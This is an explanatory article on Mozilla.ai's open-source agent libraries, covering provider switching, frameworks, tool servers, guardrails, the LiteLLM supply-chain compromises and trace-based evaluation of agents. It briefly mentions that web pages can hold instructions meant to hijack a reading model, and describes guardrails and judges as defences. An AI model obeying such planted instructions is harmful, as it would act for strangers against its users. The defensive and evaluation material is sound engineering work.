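# Mozilla.ai's agent tooling: any-agent, any-llm, mcpd and any-guardrail

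## What are the four libraries, and why did Mozilla.ai build them?

any-agent, any-llm, mcpd and any-guardrail are four open-source software libraries for people who build AI agents: programs in which a language model chooses its own steps and calls other software to carry out a task. Mozilla.ai, a sister company of the maker of the Firefox browser, released all four in 2025. An agent depends on components from several different makers. The libraries give programmers one standard way to use each kind of component, so that they can exchange one maker's product for another's with a small change to their settings. any-llm covers the services that run language models, any-agent the ready-made code for assembling agents, mcpd the tools that agents call, and any-guardrail the filters that check text for unsafe content.

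Mozilla (2023) announced Mozilla.ai on 22 March 2023 and committed $30 million to it. *Introducing Mozilla.ai* criticized the big technology and cloud companies for consolidating their control of the market. Mozilla wanted the new company to help build an independent, open-source alternative, "a real counterweight to the status quo". The first projects listed were tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and recommendation systems that would not misinform their users. The plan did not yet include agent tooling.

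The libraries came out of a later change of direction. John Dickerson, a former University of Maryland professor who had co-founded the AI monitoring firm ArthurAI, became chief executive in mid-March 2025. He said in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025) that Mozilla.ai had started as "more of a pure R&D lab", and that his job was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors. any-agent appeared in April. Mozilla says in *State of Mozilla 2025* that it pays for such work because open-source AI is increasingly as good as closed AI, but developers still find it harder to use.

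### A web-reading agent and its four dependencies

Suppose a programmer wants an agent that reads web pages and answers questions about them. A user asks it when the city museum opens on Sundays. The program sends a language model the question and a description of a tool called "fetch", which retrieves a web page. The model returns a request to fetch the museum's site. The program runs the tool and sends the page's text back to the model, which then either requests another page or answers the question.

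This is an agent because nobody specified in advance which pages to read, or how many. *Introducing Any-Agent*, Mozilla.ai's launch post for any-agent, adopts the AI company Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, the programmer's code fixes the path, while in an agent the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. A script that fetched the museum's page every morning and had a model summarise it would be a workflow.

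Even this small agent relies on four things that its programmer did not write.

The model comes from a provider, which may be a company such as OpenAI or Mistral, or a program such as Ollama that runs models on the programmer's own computer. Providers usually publish a software development kit (SDK), a code library for calling their service. The choice of provider affects cost, speed and security, as Mozilla.ai pointed out in *Introducing any-llm*. OpenAI's interface has become the common format, and some providers follow it exactly. Others, such as Mistral and Anthropic, differ slightly in the inputs they expect and the outputs they return. Moving the web reader from OpenAI to Mistral therefore means changing the code that sends the question and the code that unpacks the reply, then checking every place where the two formats differ.

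The loop (call the model, run the tool, call the model again) usually comes from an agent framework, a library that also supplies the prompts and handles the tools. LangChain and smolagents are two such frameworks. The any-agent launch post shows the same small agent written in both, answering how many seconds a leopard at full speed would need to cross the Pont des Arts in Paris. The LangChain version wraps an OpenAI model in an object called a graph and prints a stream of messages through a helper function. The smolagents version creates a `CodeAgent` and runs it. Apart from the question, almost nothing in the LangChain version can be reused in the smolagents one.

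The fetch tool is also a separate program. It is an MCP server, which offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that agents use to find and call tools. Anthropic released MCP as open source. Because the format is shared, a programmer can switch to a different fetch server without changing how the agent communicates with it. But the server still has to be started in the right version and with the right passwords. In most frameworks the agent does this, as Mozilla.ai described in *Meet mcpd*, and each framework handles it slightly differently. So the start-up code changes when the programmer switches either the server or the framework. It may also differ between the programmer's laptop, the test system and the machine that serves real users, and those versions diverge over time.

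The last component is the guardrail, a model or rule that checks what goes into or out of an AI system and flags or blocks whatever breaks a policy. The web reader especially needs one, because strangers write the pages it reads and a page can contain instructions meant to hijack the model. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai described guardrails built from small models trained to classify unsafe text, and from larger generative models carefully prompted to act as judges. A single guardrail usually covers only some of the possible harms. Most also prepare the text, run the model and turn the result into a verdict in their own way, so a programmer who wants to try a second one has to rewrite all three steps.

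Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier or library once software depends on it. None of the rewrites above is very hard for a program this small, but the work grows with the size of the program and the number of parts that change, since a new framework may have its own way of calling the provider and starting the tools.

### The releases

any-agent came first, in April 2025. A programmer describes the agent once and names the framework in a single setting, such as `langchain` or `smolagents`, and any-agent translates the description into that framework's own code. It also puts the logs of different frameworks into one format, so that people can compare runs.

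any-llm followed on 22 July 2025, the date on Hugging Face's *Introducing any-llm* (2025), a copy of the launch post on a site where developers share models. In any-llm the provider is part of the model's name. The text `mistral/mistral-small-latest` selects Mistral and then one of its models, and replies come back in OpenAI's format whichever provider produced them.

mcpd replaces the scattered start-up code with one file that lists the tool servers an agent needs. As it happens, the sample file in the launch post contains exactly the server that the web reader wants. Its entry reads `uvx::mcp-server-fetch@2025.4.7`, which gives the program that launches the server, the server's name and the exact version. mcpd runs as a program of its own, and agents connect to it instead of starting servers themselves.

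Accounts of its release date differ. SiliconANGLE reported on 22 August 2025 that mcpd had launched that week. In a later post, *mcpd Plugins*, Mozilla.ai wrote that it shipped mcpd in October "as a 'requirements.txt for agentic systems'". That phrase is also the subtitle of the launch post, so the likeliest reading is that the software was public in August and the blog post came in October. The August report is in any case the one from the time. (It also described mcpd as a curated registry of servers, which does not match the launch post: mcpd lists and runs whatever servers the programmer chooses.)

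any-guardrail was due in the last week of August 2025, according to the same report. It wraps the three steps of each guardrail so that the programmer supplies only a guardrail's name and a piece of text, and gets back a verdict on whether the text is acceptable. Its launch post mentions the other three libraries as existing tools, which makes it the last of the four, and Mozilla.ai counted it among the year's releases in its review of 2025, *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*. The week itself rests on an announced plan.

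### The "Choice-first Stack"

Mozilla.ai calls these tools the Choice-first Stack. The company explains in *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications* that developers pick a tool for building the agent, send its model calls through any-llm, declare its tool servers in mcpd, and check its outputs with any-guardrail. It says they can then change any of these parts "without rewriting orchestration logic", the code that decides what happens in what order. The programmer of the web reader, for example, could switch from OpenAI to Mistral, or later replace the guardrail, and leave the rest of the program alone. The review of 2025 applies the name to eight tools, including a gateway and a store for providers' keys, but the four libraries are the core of the stack.

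Mozilla.ai describes its aim as interoperability and avoiding lock-in, but the launch posts give rather different reasons. Only the any-llm post is mainly about lock-in, and it opens with the worry of being tied to one provider. For any-guardrail, and to a large extent for any-agent, the main reason is that nobody knows in advance which of the many guardrails or frameworks will work best for a given job, and trying them one by one takes too much work. The reason given for mcpd is to keep the same setup on every machine. Dickerson gave SiliconANGLE another: people who take a server from a public registry, he said, "have no idea if you can trust them or how secure they are".

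Comparing frameworks only requires a quick switch, but avoiding lock-in also requires that the agent still do its job afterwards. The any-agent launch post gives good reason for caution about this. Frameworks add their own prompt text, which the programmer never sees. By default, smolagents makes the model write Python code for every task, under instructions fixed inside the library, and LlamaIndex has fixed text for handling errors. Mozilla.ai warned that two frameworks will produce different behaviour even with the model's randomness turned down to zero, because the model receives different words. If the programmer changes one setting to move the web reader from LangChain to smolagents, the program will still run, but the programmer has to test whether it still finds the museum's opening hours.

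A shared interface is also a dependency. The web reader built on all four libraries no longer depends directly on Mistral's SDK or LangChain's conventions, but it depends on Mozilla.ai to keep up with both. Mozilla publishes any-llm, any-agent and any-guardrail under the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, change and maintain the code. If the company stopped maintaining them, users could keep the libraries going, but they would have to do the work themselves. The risk is real, since tinyagent, a small framework also made by Mozilla.ai, has already taken any-agent's place in the stack.

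### Dickerson's case for the control layer

In July 2026 the chief executive restated the argument, which the launch posts had addressed to programmers, for the people who pay the bills (Dickerson, 2026, *The Control Layer*). He says companies experimented with generative AI in 2023, dropped about 90% of those projects in 2024, put the rest into use in 2025, and in 2026 used up their annual budgets "in months or less".

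He named three problems that came with this growth. First, most teams use dozens of models, each with its own prices and limits, and even a company that buys only from OpenAI will have teams using several generations of its models. Second, costs are hard to predict. A feature that costs $200 a month in testing can cost $20,000 a month once real users arrive, and many teams find out from the invoice. Third, regulated industries such as finance and healthcare need records of which model gave what answer to whom, and he thinks existing infrastructure can't supply them. For now, teams handle outages with home-made code and track spending in spreadsheets.

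Dickerson concluded from this that "control is the new moat", a moat being business slang for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He argued that companies used to compete on which model they had, but the best models are growing more alike and there are now good alternatives at every level, down to models that run on a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi computer. In his view, the lasting advantage goes to whoever can run models reliably, cheaply and safely, which takes a layer of software above them. That layer would choose a model for each request, show what the AI is doing, and enforce spending limits and other policies across the organisation. It would also let a company change providers without rewriting its applications, as Mozilla.ai had promised any-llm would a year earlier.

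The practical claim is easy to accept, since a company using many models needs to know what they cost, whether or not the models are alike. The claim about lasting value is weaker because it depends on models being close substitutes. Where one provider's model is clearly better at a job, the freedom to leave that provider isn't worth much. Dickerson also offers his figures as illustrations from experience, so they show that such a cost overrun can happen, but not how often. Control layers also have competitors. The software directory OpenAlternative's *Otari* page presents Otari, Mozilla.ai's gateway, as an alternative to gateways from OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare. If customers can change their control layer as easily as Mozilla.ai wants them to change models, a control layer may be useful to own without giving the company that sells it much of an advantage.

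Mozilla.ai is such a company, and Dickerson's essay presents Otari as its answer to the problems he describes. The gateway's code is open and free for anyone to run, but the company also sells subscriptions, a hosted version, and deployment and support for businesses, according to *Otari by Mozilla AI*. An earlier product, the Agent Platform, was also built on the libraries. Mozilla.ai opened an early version in October 2025 for office workers who want to automate routine tasks without programming. Every agent on the platform runs on any-llm, and mcpd manages its tool servers. Dickerson told SiliconANGLE that the platform would use the open-source components but would not be open source itself, and that he planned to seek outside investment in early 2026.

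Mozilla.ai's commercial interest may affect which dependencies it treats as a problem, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Mozilla's non-profit parent owns the company and has a claim on its profits. In July 2025 Mozilla.ai recommended any-llm partly because it needed no gateway, and described rival gateways as an extra layer of complexity and a dependency on outside services. Both points still hold for a lone programmer with a web-reading agent, but Mozilla.ai now recommends a gateway for the customer in Dickerson's essay, an organisation with many teams and one budget.

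## How does any-llm let a program change model providers?

any-llm is a Python library, so a program imports it and calls its functions like any others. If the web reader uses Mistral, it sends the question about the museum to the model like this:

```python
from any_llm import completion

response = completion(
    model="mistral/mistral-small-latest",
    messages=messages,
)
answer = response.choices[0].message.content
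```

The variable `messages` holds the conversation so far. any-llm splits the model's name at the slash to get the provider and the model.

any-llm uses the provider's name to choose an adapter, the code that translates between any-llm's format and that provider's. Some adapters are whole folders of code, while others are a single row of settings, according to *Providers*, the list in Mozilla.ai's current documentation. The adapter also needs a key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. For Mistral, the adapter reads the key from `MISTRAL_API_KEY`, a setting that the programmer keeps outside the code.

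The adapter then converts the question to Mistral's format and passes it to Mistral's official SDK. The SDK opens the connection, authenticates the caller, retries if something fails, and sends the request directly to Mistral. When the reply arrives, the adapter copies its contents into a `ChatCompletion` object, OpenAI's structure for a reply, so the last line of the example works with any provider. *Introduction*, the opening page of the documentation, explains that any-llm also converts the providers' different error messages into one set. The program therefore needs only one piece of code to handle a rejected key.

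To move the web reader to OpenAI, the programmer changes one line:

```python
    model="openai/gpt-4o-mini",
```

The documentation now also shows a form with `provider` and `model` as separate settings. With either form, the programmer also needs an OpenAI key and has to install any-llm's OpenAI support, because the library lets people install only the providers they use.

### Where the providers still differ

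any-llm can pass on a feature only if the provider offers it and the adapter supports it. *Providers* sets out 13 features for 56 services and local programs. All but two of the 56 can return a chat reply, but beyond that the gaps are frequent. Only about one in five accepts batches, large sets of requests that the provider works through later. Four of the entries show how uneven the support is (llamafile is a program that runs models on the user's own computer):

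| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral | llamafile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Streaming (the reply arrives piece by piece) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reasoning text alongside the reply | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Images as input | yes | yes | no | no |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers for comparing texts) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Batches | yes | yes | yes | no |
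| Responses (a newer interface meant for agents) | yes | no | no | no |

A web reader that sends screenshots to OpenAI therefore can't move to Mistral by changing one line. The "no" for OpenAI's reasoning text means only that the reasoning doesn't come back with the chat reply. *Supported Providers*, another version of the list, explains that this column doesn't record whether a provider has reasoning models. The table also describes providers, not individual models, so the programmer still has to look up whether a particular model accepts images. A program can check some of this while running, using the yes-or-no flags that any-llm keeps for each provider, which *Provider* documents.

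Mozilla.ai calls half of the 56 entries "verified", which means it has an API key for the provider, tests the adapter automatically and repairs it when it breaks. A volunteer tested each of the other adapters, including those for Cohere and Perplexity, once against the real service, and Mozilla.ai now relies on users to report faults in them.

any-llm also works with services that follow OpenAI's format but aren't on the list. If a programmer selects `openai` as the provider and substitutes another service's address, any-llm will send that service whatever OpenAI key it finds in the settings, without any warning. The documentation recommends a separate function, `create_openai_compatible`, that avoids this.

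### The argument over official SDKs

any-llm was a latecomer. LiteLLM, a much more widely used library, already offered one interface to many providers, and it does so by writing its own code for each provider's API, the set of web requests that the provider's service accepts. In *Introducing any-llm*, Mozilla.ai praised LiteLLM's coverage but argued that rewriting the providers' interfaces leads to incompatibilities and unexpected changes in behaviour. It had complaints about the other options as well. AISuite, a library by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, had not had a release since December 2024. OpenRouter and Portkey put a proxy, an intermediate server, between the program and the provider.

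In July 2025, AMeckes presented any-llm on behalf of its developers in *Show HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where commenters questioned its use of providers' own SDKs. The commenter swyx, who had had no compatibility problems with text, asked which ones had actually come up and doubted that any router could avoid rewriting interfaces, since making them uniform is "basically the whole job". Another, chuckhend, pointed out that SDKs change too, so any-llm would have to keep up with those instead. A third, scosman, preferred a library without SDKs, because the provider Together's SDK had brought in an extra package of about 60 megabytes for a single feature, and an SDK that requires particular versions of other packages can conflict with the rest of a project.

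AMeckes conceded that both libraries rewrite interfaces, only at different layers, and that the choice to use SDKs reflected "maintenance preferences, not some fundamental flaw in LiteLLM's approach". The remaining argument for SDKs was a bet that providers are better at maintaining their own SDKs than outsiders are at imitating their APIs. On this view, SDKs break less often and more predictably, and they include features such as retries. AMeckes agreed that both methods work well for ordinary text, and expected trouble mostly with streaming, timeouts and newly released features.

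Some of the thread's readers had run into such problems. One reported that LiteLLM had recently lost the reasoning text from DeepSeek's models, and another that its structured output for Ollama had been broken for months. LiteLLM has since described others in its incident reports. In February 2026, a change meant to fix its handling of OpenAI's SDK added an empty setting to requests, and every embedding request to vLLM, a program for running models, failed for about three hours. In July, a new version moved certain instructions to a different place in requests to Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. The replies were still correct, but Amazon could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests, and the affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold.

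These cases confirm that translation is fragile, but they give little support to Mozilla.ai's argument for using official SDKs. In both, the fault lay in what LiteLLM put into the request. any-llm's adapters also have to decide which settings to pass on and where the instructions go, and an official SDK will still send a badly arranged request. The argument is more convincing for the work that SDKs do take over, such as connections, logins and retries, and it applies only where the provider has its own SDK.

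### Version 1.0 and the Go version

Mozilla.ai released any-llm 1.0 in November 2025 and promised a stable interface, with notice before any changes. *Run Any LLM with a Single API* lists the additions since the launch, including the Responses interface, a way to list a provider's models, reusable connections that save time, and a common format for reasoning text. Batch support was still planned at that point. According to its *API Reference*, the library now also accepts requests in Anthropic's Messages format for any provider, so OpenAI's format is no longer the only one that works across providers.

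A version for Go, a programming language popular for server software, followed in February 2026 with support for eight providers. To switch providers, the programmer changes the model's name and the line that imports the provider's package. Mozilla.ai redesigned the library to suit Go's conventions instead of translating the Python code line by line. By April, the project's GitHub page, *any-llm-go*, listed ten providers.

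The Go version can't always follow the principle of using a provider's own SDK. Groq, DeepSeek, Mistral and llamafile had no dedicated Go SDK, as Mozilla.ai explained in *Run OpenAI, Claude, Mistral, llamafile, and more from one interface*, so any-llm-go reaches all four through a shared adapter for OpenAI's format. With the adapter, adding a new provider takes only about 50 lines of code. But Groq doesn't maintain the code that any-llm-go uses to call it, so Mozilla.ai and its volunteers have to keep up with Groq's quirks, much as LiteLLM's developers would.

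The launch table for Go and the current Python table list different features for llamafile. The Go table lists streaming and embeddings but no reasoning text, while the Python table lists only reasoning text of the three. The tables date from different months, but some of the gaps in them seem likely to come from the adapters rather than the providers.

### From "no gateway" to Otari

One selling point of any-llm at its launch was that it didn't need a gateway, which is a proxy that can also manage keys, budgets and logs. This also drew an objection in the Hacker News thread. A commenter called honorable_coder wrote that if every application carries its own copy of the library, a company has no central place for usage limits, filters and logs, and has to update every copy to change a rule. AMeckes answered that anyone who wanted a proxy could add one.

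Mozilla.ai soon supplied a gateway itself. *One API for all*, a report on version 1.0 by the German technology site heise, mentioned an optional gateway that several teams or customers could share. In about March 2026, the project's README, *any llm*, described it as a separate server that issues virtual keys. These keys work only at the gateway, so an employee or an application can use a provider without seeing the real key. The gateway also recorded the tokens and cost of each request and enforced budgets that reset every day, week or month. By about August, the README referred readers to Otari for these features instead.

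*Introducing Otari* says the challenge is now running language models well rather than accessing them. Otari keeps the earlier gateway's functions and adds several more, such as passing a request to a second provider when the first fails. It can also search the web, fetch pages and run code on its own server for any model, according to its home page, *Any model. One gateway. Your rules*. If the web reader used Otari, it would not need its own fetch tool.

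All this is less simple than any-llm was. A company that runs Otari itself has to install, update and monitor another server, and if that server stops, every application behind it loses access to its models. A company that uses the hosted version sends its traffic through Mozilla.ai. It pays a 4.5% fee when it tops up its balance, though requests made with its own provider keys are free.

Mozilla.ai also says in *Own your AI Stack* that Otari tracks only data such as token counts and model names, and that prompts and replies never reach its servers. That can be true when the customer runs the gateway. But under the instructions for the hosted version, users point their coding agent at an otari.ai address, so their prompts have to pass through it.

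Programmers can still use any-llm alone. *Providers* now includes Otari, OpenRouter and Portkey, so a program can switch between a direct connection and a gateway the same way it changes providers.

### One library with everyone's keys

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. They had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traced the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised earlier. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it.

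LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but a cyber alert from England's National Health Service gives a window of about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. A later estimate of the damage, more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines, deserves some caution because it comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

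A program that calls five providers through one library has to give that library five keys. An attacker who gets into the library can take them all and run up bills on each account. Mozilla.ai made this point in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, which ends by inviting LiteLLM's users to switch to any-llm. The risk is greater for a gateway, including Otari, because it holds a whole organisation's keys. Otari encrypts stored keys, according to Mozilla.ai's *Otari: Own Your AI Stack*, but it has to decrypt them to make a request, and malicious code inside the gateway could read them then.

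any-llm publishes its releases through a PyPI system called trusted publishing. No maintainer holds a password or token for PyPI. Instead, PyPI accepts a release only from one particular automated workflow on GitHub, which proves its identity afresh each time. This blocks the route that the attackers took in March, since there is no long-lived publishing token to steal. Mozilla.ai went further and wrote that a compromised developer account "cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

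That claim is too strong. PyPI's *Security model* warns that weaknesses in the workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise". LiteLLM, for example, adopted trusted publishing itself after March, as its chief executive, Dholakia, reported in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, but on 21 October its release pipeline published another malicious version.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that the company accidentally published an internal key in May and never revoked it. The attacker used the key to reach an account with full control of LiteLLM's GitHub projects, and from there reached the pipeline. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. any-llm's releases are likewise only as safe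 as the GitHub accounts that can change or approve its workflow.

Trusted publishing also doesn't protect the packages that any-llm relies on, and the SDK design adds a risk that nobody raised on Hacker News. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's official Python SDK. LiteLLM's *Security Update* told users they were safe because LiteLLM calls Mistral's API directly and never loads that SDK. A program that used any-llm's Mistral support and had installed the malicious version would not have had this protection. Mozilla.ai advises users to specify the exact version of every package and check its digital fingerprint before installing it, which helps against both kinds of attack.

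### How many people use it

any-llm is small next to its main rival. Mozilla.ai put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month in March 2026. For any-llm it claimed "thousands of Python developers" in February. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since automated systems download a package again each time they rebuild a program, and a download count can be far larger than the number of people behind it. Still, the gap is so wide that it can hardly be an artefact of the counting.

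any-llm had 1,888 stars on GitHub in mid-April 2026. Users star projects they like or want to find again. Otari had 267 stars by about July, according to SourcePulse, a site that tracks such projects. LangChain's documentation describes a package, `langchain-anyllm`, that lets a LangChain agent use any provider any-llm supports. The package makes any-llm easier to adopt, but it doesn't show how many people have done so.

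The most recent evidence is from an online hackathon for Otari that ran from 28 October to 11 November 2026. *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* (Rein, 2026) reports that 252 people registered and 98 submitted a project. The winning entry, Peeblo, is a group of AI assistants for the workplace chat service Slack, each with its own Otari key. Its maker also contributed 26 changes to Otari and any-llm. A competition attracts people who may never use the product again, so these numbers are better evidence of interest than of regular use.

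The hackathon was still a useful test. Participants opened 165 issues, and some involved functions that companies would buy a gateway for. A single request could exceed the spending limit. When an agent called several tools in one request, Otari counted and billed only the last step. Otari also let requests through when a guardrail produced no decision, but it now blocks them.

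## How do any-agent and mcpd make agent frameworks and tools replaceable?

any-agent does for the agent framework what any-llm does for the provider. This is the web reader on LangChain, the framework that the first setting names:

```python
from any_agent import AgentConfig, AnyAgent
from any_agent.config import MCPStdio

agent = AnyAgent.create(
    "langchain",
    AgentConfig(
        instructions="Answer questions by reading web pages",
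        model_id="mistral:mistral-small-latest",
        tools=[MCPStdio(command="uvx", args=["mcp-server-fetch"])],
    ),
)
trace = agent.run("When does the city museum open on Sundays?")
```

The programmer can move the agent to smolagents or OpenAI's Agents SDK by installing that framework and changing `"langchain"` to `"smolagents"` or `"openai"`. The model, instructions and tools stay the same. any-agent starts the fetch server and passes the server's tools to the framework.

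Behind the setting, any-agent creates a different object for each framework. *any-agent Documentation*, in its version of July 2025, gives these defaults, along with the setting that stops an agent from running too long:

| Framework | Object that any-agent creates | Setting that limits a run |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `create_react_agent` | `recursion_limit` |
| smolagents | `ToolCallingAgent` | `max_steps` |
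| OpenAI Agents SDK | `Agent` | `max_turns` |
| Google ADK | `LlmAgent` | `max_llm_calls` |
| Agno | `Agent` | `tool_call_limit` |
| LlamaIndex | `FunctionAgent` | none yet |

At that time all six reached their models through LiteLLM. any-agent now uses any-llm by default, according to *Models*.

### Same code, different behaviour

The common interface does not cover the limits in the last column, which differ in both name and what they count. Agno counts tool calls, while Google's framework counts model calls. If the web reader requests one page at a time, a limit of three lets it fetch three pages under Agno but only two under Google's framework, where it needs the third model call to answer.

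A programmer can work around this with a callback, a piece of code that any-agent runs before or after each model call and each tool call. A callback that counts fetches and stops the agent after the third works the same way in every framework. But any-agent lets programmers use features that only one framework has, such as the output checks in OpenAI's SDK, and an agent that relies on those features is no longer portable.

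The hidden prompts and error texts that Mozilla.ai warned about at the launch are harder to deal with. Suppose the museum's site doesn't respond. One framework might give the model only the error message, and another might add a sentence telling it to try again. The first agent might then answer from memory while the second fetches the page on its next attempt, even though the programmer wrote the same code for both.

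Frameworks can also differ in how the model acts. By default, smolagents uses `CodeAgent`, which has the model write Python, so the model could fetch five pages in one step by writing a short loop. smolagents also has `ToolCallingAgent`, which writes each call as JSON, according to Hugging Face's smolagents documentation. The JSON approach is closer to how the other frameworks work.

any-agent uses `ToolCallingAgent` by default. That makes a switch to smolagents less of a shock, but it also removes the thing that most distinguishes smolagents from its rivals. Someone who tests six frameworks through any-agent is testing them as any-agent sets them up, and smolagents might do better or worse in its usual form.

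### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Since a switch can change behaviour, the programmer needs to see what changed. Each call to `agent.run` returns a trace, the ordered record of the run. For the museum question, it would contain at least three entries, called spans: a model call that requests the page, the fetch with its input and output, and a second model call that produces the answer. The trace also records the tokens, the cost and the time taken. any-agent writes it in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, so programmers can send it to any monitoring tool that accepts that format.

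Mozilla.ai calls its approach to testing "trace-first" because it examines the steps of a run as well as the final answer. For example, three runs of the web reader might all correctly answer "10 a.m." In the first, the agent reads the museum's page of opening hours. In the second, it fetches nothing and the model guesses correctly. In the third, it takes the hours from an old travel blog. A test that checks only the answer would pass all three runs, even though only the first agent is reliable.

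A few lines of code are enough to catch the second run:

```python
fetched = any(
    span.attributes["gen_ai.tool.name"] == "fetch"
    for span in trace.spans
    if span.is_tool_execution()
)
```

The third run passes this check, since the agent did fetch a page. The programmer could add a check on the page's address, but some questions are harder to put into code. For those, any-agent has two kinds of LLM-as-a-judge, a language model that scores the work against written criteria. `LlmJudge` sends a question and the text of the run to a model in a single call. `AgentJudge` is an agent with tools for looking up parts of the trace, and the programmer can give it more, such as a web search to check the facts independently. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluation* describes `AgentJudge` as the most flexible method but also the slowest and most expensive, and recommends ordinary code wherever it is sufficient.

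Mozilla.ai's tutorial, *Your First Agent Evaluation*, uses a similar web agent. The agent has to name the film that won the Goya Award for best film in 2024 and give its audience score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The code checks require fewer than 20,000 tokens, at most ten steps and at least one web search. An `AgentJudge` then checks that the agent visited Rotten Tomatoes and took the audience's score, not the critics'. The tutorial uses a larger model for the judge than for the agent because models tend to favour their own output. It also warns that a judge can reach different verdicts on the same answer when a criterion is ambiguous.

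A common format lets programmers run the same checks on every framework, but it doesn't make all the numbers comparable. In *Tracing*, Mozilla.ai describes the traces as standardized in structure and invites readers to look for differences in their content. A framework with a long hidden prompt uses more tokens on every call, so its agent may fail a token limit even if it took exactly the same steps as another framework's agent. The trace may also omit that prompt, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes it optional to record the system instructions, the standing text that a model receives separately from the conversation. If they aren't recorded, the programmer can see that two agents behaved differently but not why.

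One run per framework is also too little to compare them reliably, since a model can act differently each time. A fair comparison would need many questions and repeated runs. The launch post recommends any-agent for such comparisons but gives no results from one.

### From any-agent to tinyagent

By May 2026 any-agent was in "soft deprecation". Mozilla.ai would still publish it and accept security and bug fixes, but planned no new features. In the project's README, *any-agent*, the company wrote that any-agent had started out as a "research project" for comparing frameworks and working out the smallest interface they could share. The project produced tinyagent, a separate package that Mozilla.ai recommended for new projects. any-agent remained the choice for people who specifically needed several frameworks.

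The description "research project" fits the launch post, which was mostly about experiments. It fits less well with the product page, *Compare and Run Any Agent Framework from One Interface*. There, Mozilla.ai presented any-agent as "the universal interface" for both building and evaluating agents, and as already integrated with its Agent Platform.

A talk from the same month suggests why a wrapper for many frameworks had come to seem less necessary. de la Iglesia Castro and Eynard (2026), in *Own your AI agent*, their slides for Mozilla.ai, argue that all agents consist of the same five things: a model, tools, instructions, callbacks and a loop. They include Anthropic's Claude Code, a large commercial coding agent, and conclude that bigger agents have more tools and callbacks but the same loop. In outline, the loop is short:

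```text
repeat:
    send the messages and tool descriptions to the model
    add the model's reply to the messages
    if the reply requests no tools, return it as the answer
    otherwise run each requested tool
    and add the results to the messages
```

tinyagent is a small Python version of this loop, with any-llm underneath. It follows a design from Hugging Face's *Tiny Agents in Python*, which describes an agent as "essentially a while loop" around a program that can call MCP servers. Mozilla.ai's selling point is that a programmer can read the whole loop in one sitting. This is also a partial answer to the problem of hidden prompts, because whatever text a small library adds is easy to find.

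The loop in the slides ends only when the model stops requesting tools. It has no limit on turns or time, so a web reader that never found the opening hours could go on fetching pages and spending money. Callbacks can add limits, and the sample one in the *tinyagent* README stops the agent when it tries to make a sixth tool call. Another could refuse any address outside the museum's site, or ask a person before the agent does something risky. When a tool fails, de la Iglesia Castro and Eynard return the error to the model as text, and the model can try something else.

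tinyagent keeps any-agent's traces, both judges and the support for MCP tools. For people who already ran any-agent with `"tinyagent"` as the framework, the move is easy, since `AnyAgent.create("tinyagent", AgentConfig(...))` becomes `TinyAgent.create(AgentConfig(...))`. People whose agents ran on LangChain have to change frameworks, with all the retesting that involves.

Mozilla.ai gave up the ability to switch easily between agent frameworks. A tinyagent user can still change the model's provider with one setting, but anyone who outgrows tinyagent has to rewrite the agent by hand for another framework, which any-agent was supposed to make unnecessary. The shared-loop argument is a reasonable defence for simple agents like the web reader, but it is weaker for programmers who chose a framework for something other than its loop, such as LangChain's graphs or the Python that smolagents writes.

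The company's pages are inconsistent about the change. *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications* had tinyagent in place of any-agent by late October 2026. But a month later, any-agent's *Introduction* still read "One interface. Every agent framework." and did not mention the deprecation, so a newcomer who started there could easily build on a library that will get no new features.

### How mcpd runs the tools

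In the any-agent example, the agent starts its own fetch server. mcpd takes over that job, following a file called `.mcpd.toml`:

```toml
[[servers]]
  name = "fetch"
  package = "uvx::mcp-server-fetch@2025.4.7"
  tools = ["fetch"]
```

The file fixes, or pins, the server's version and lists the tools that agents may use. The list matters more for servers that offer many tools. One of Mozilla.ai's examples runs a server for GitHub, where programmers store code and propose changes to it. The file allows only two of the server's tools, one that lists proposed changes and one that reads them, so an agent can't use the server to approve or delete anything.

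The command `mcpd daemon` then starts mcpd, which keeps running in the background. It launches each server as a subprocess, a separate program it controls. *mcpd*, the project's README, shows how agents reach the tools over HTTP, the web's protocol. When the web reader needs the museum's page, it sends a request with the page's address to `/api/v1/servers/fetch/tools/fetch`. mcpd passes the request to the fetch server as text input, waits for the output and returns it to the agent. The agent can be written in any programming language.

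mcpd's SDK turns the permitted tools into ordinary Python functions, so Python programmers don't have to write the HTTP requests themselves. `mcpd_client.agent_tools()` returns these functions as a list for any-agent's `tools` setting. The start-up code then doesn't have to change when the programmer switches to a new framework or server version.

Replacing the server with another maker's takes slightly more work. If the new server's tool is named `get_page`, the programmer has to change the list of permitted tools as well as the package. The model will probably still use the tool correctly, because it reads the new tool's description, but the trace check above will fail every run until someone changes the name there too.

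### Secrets and shared servers

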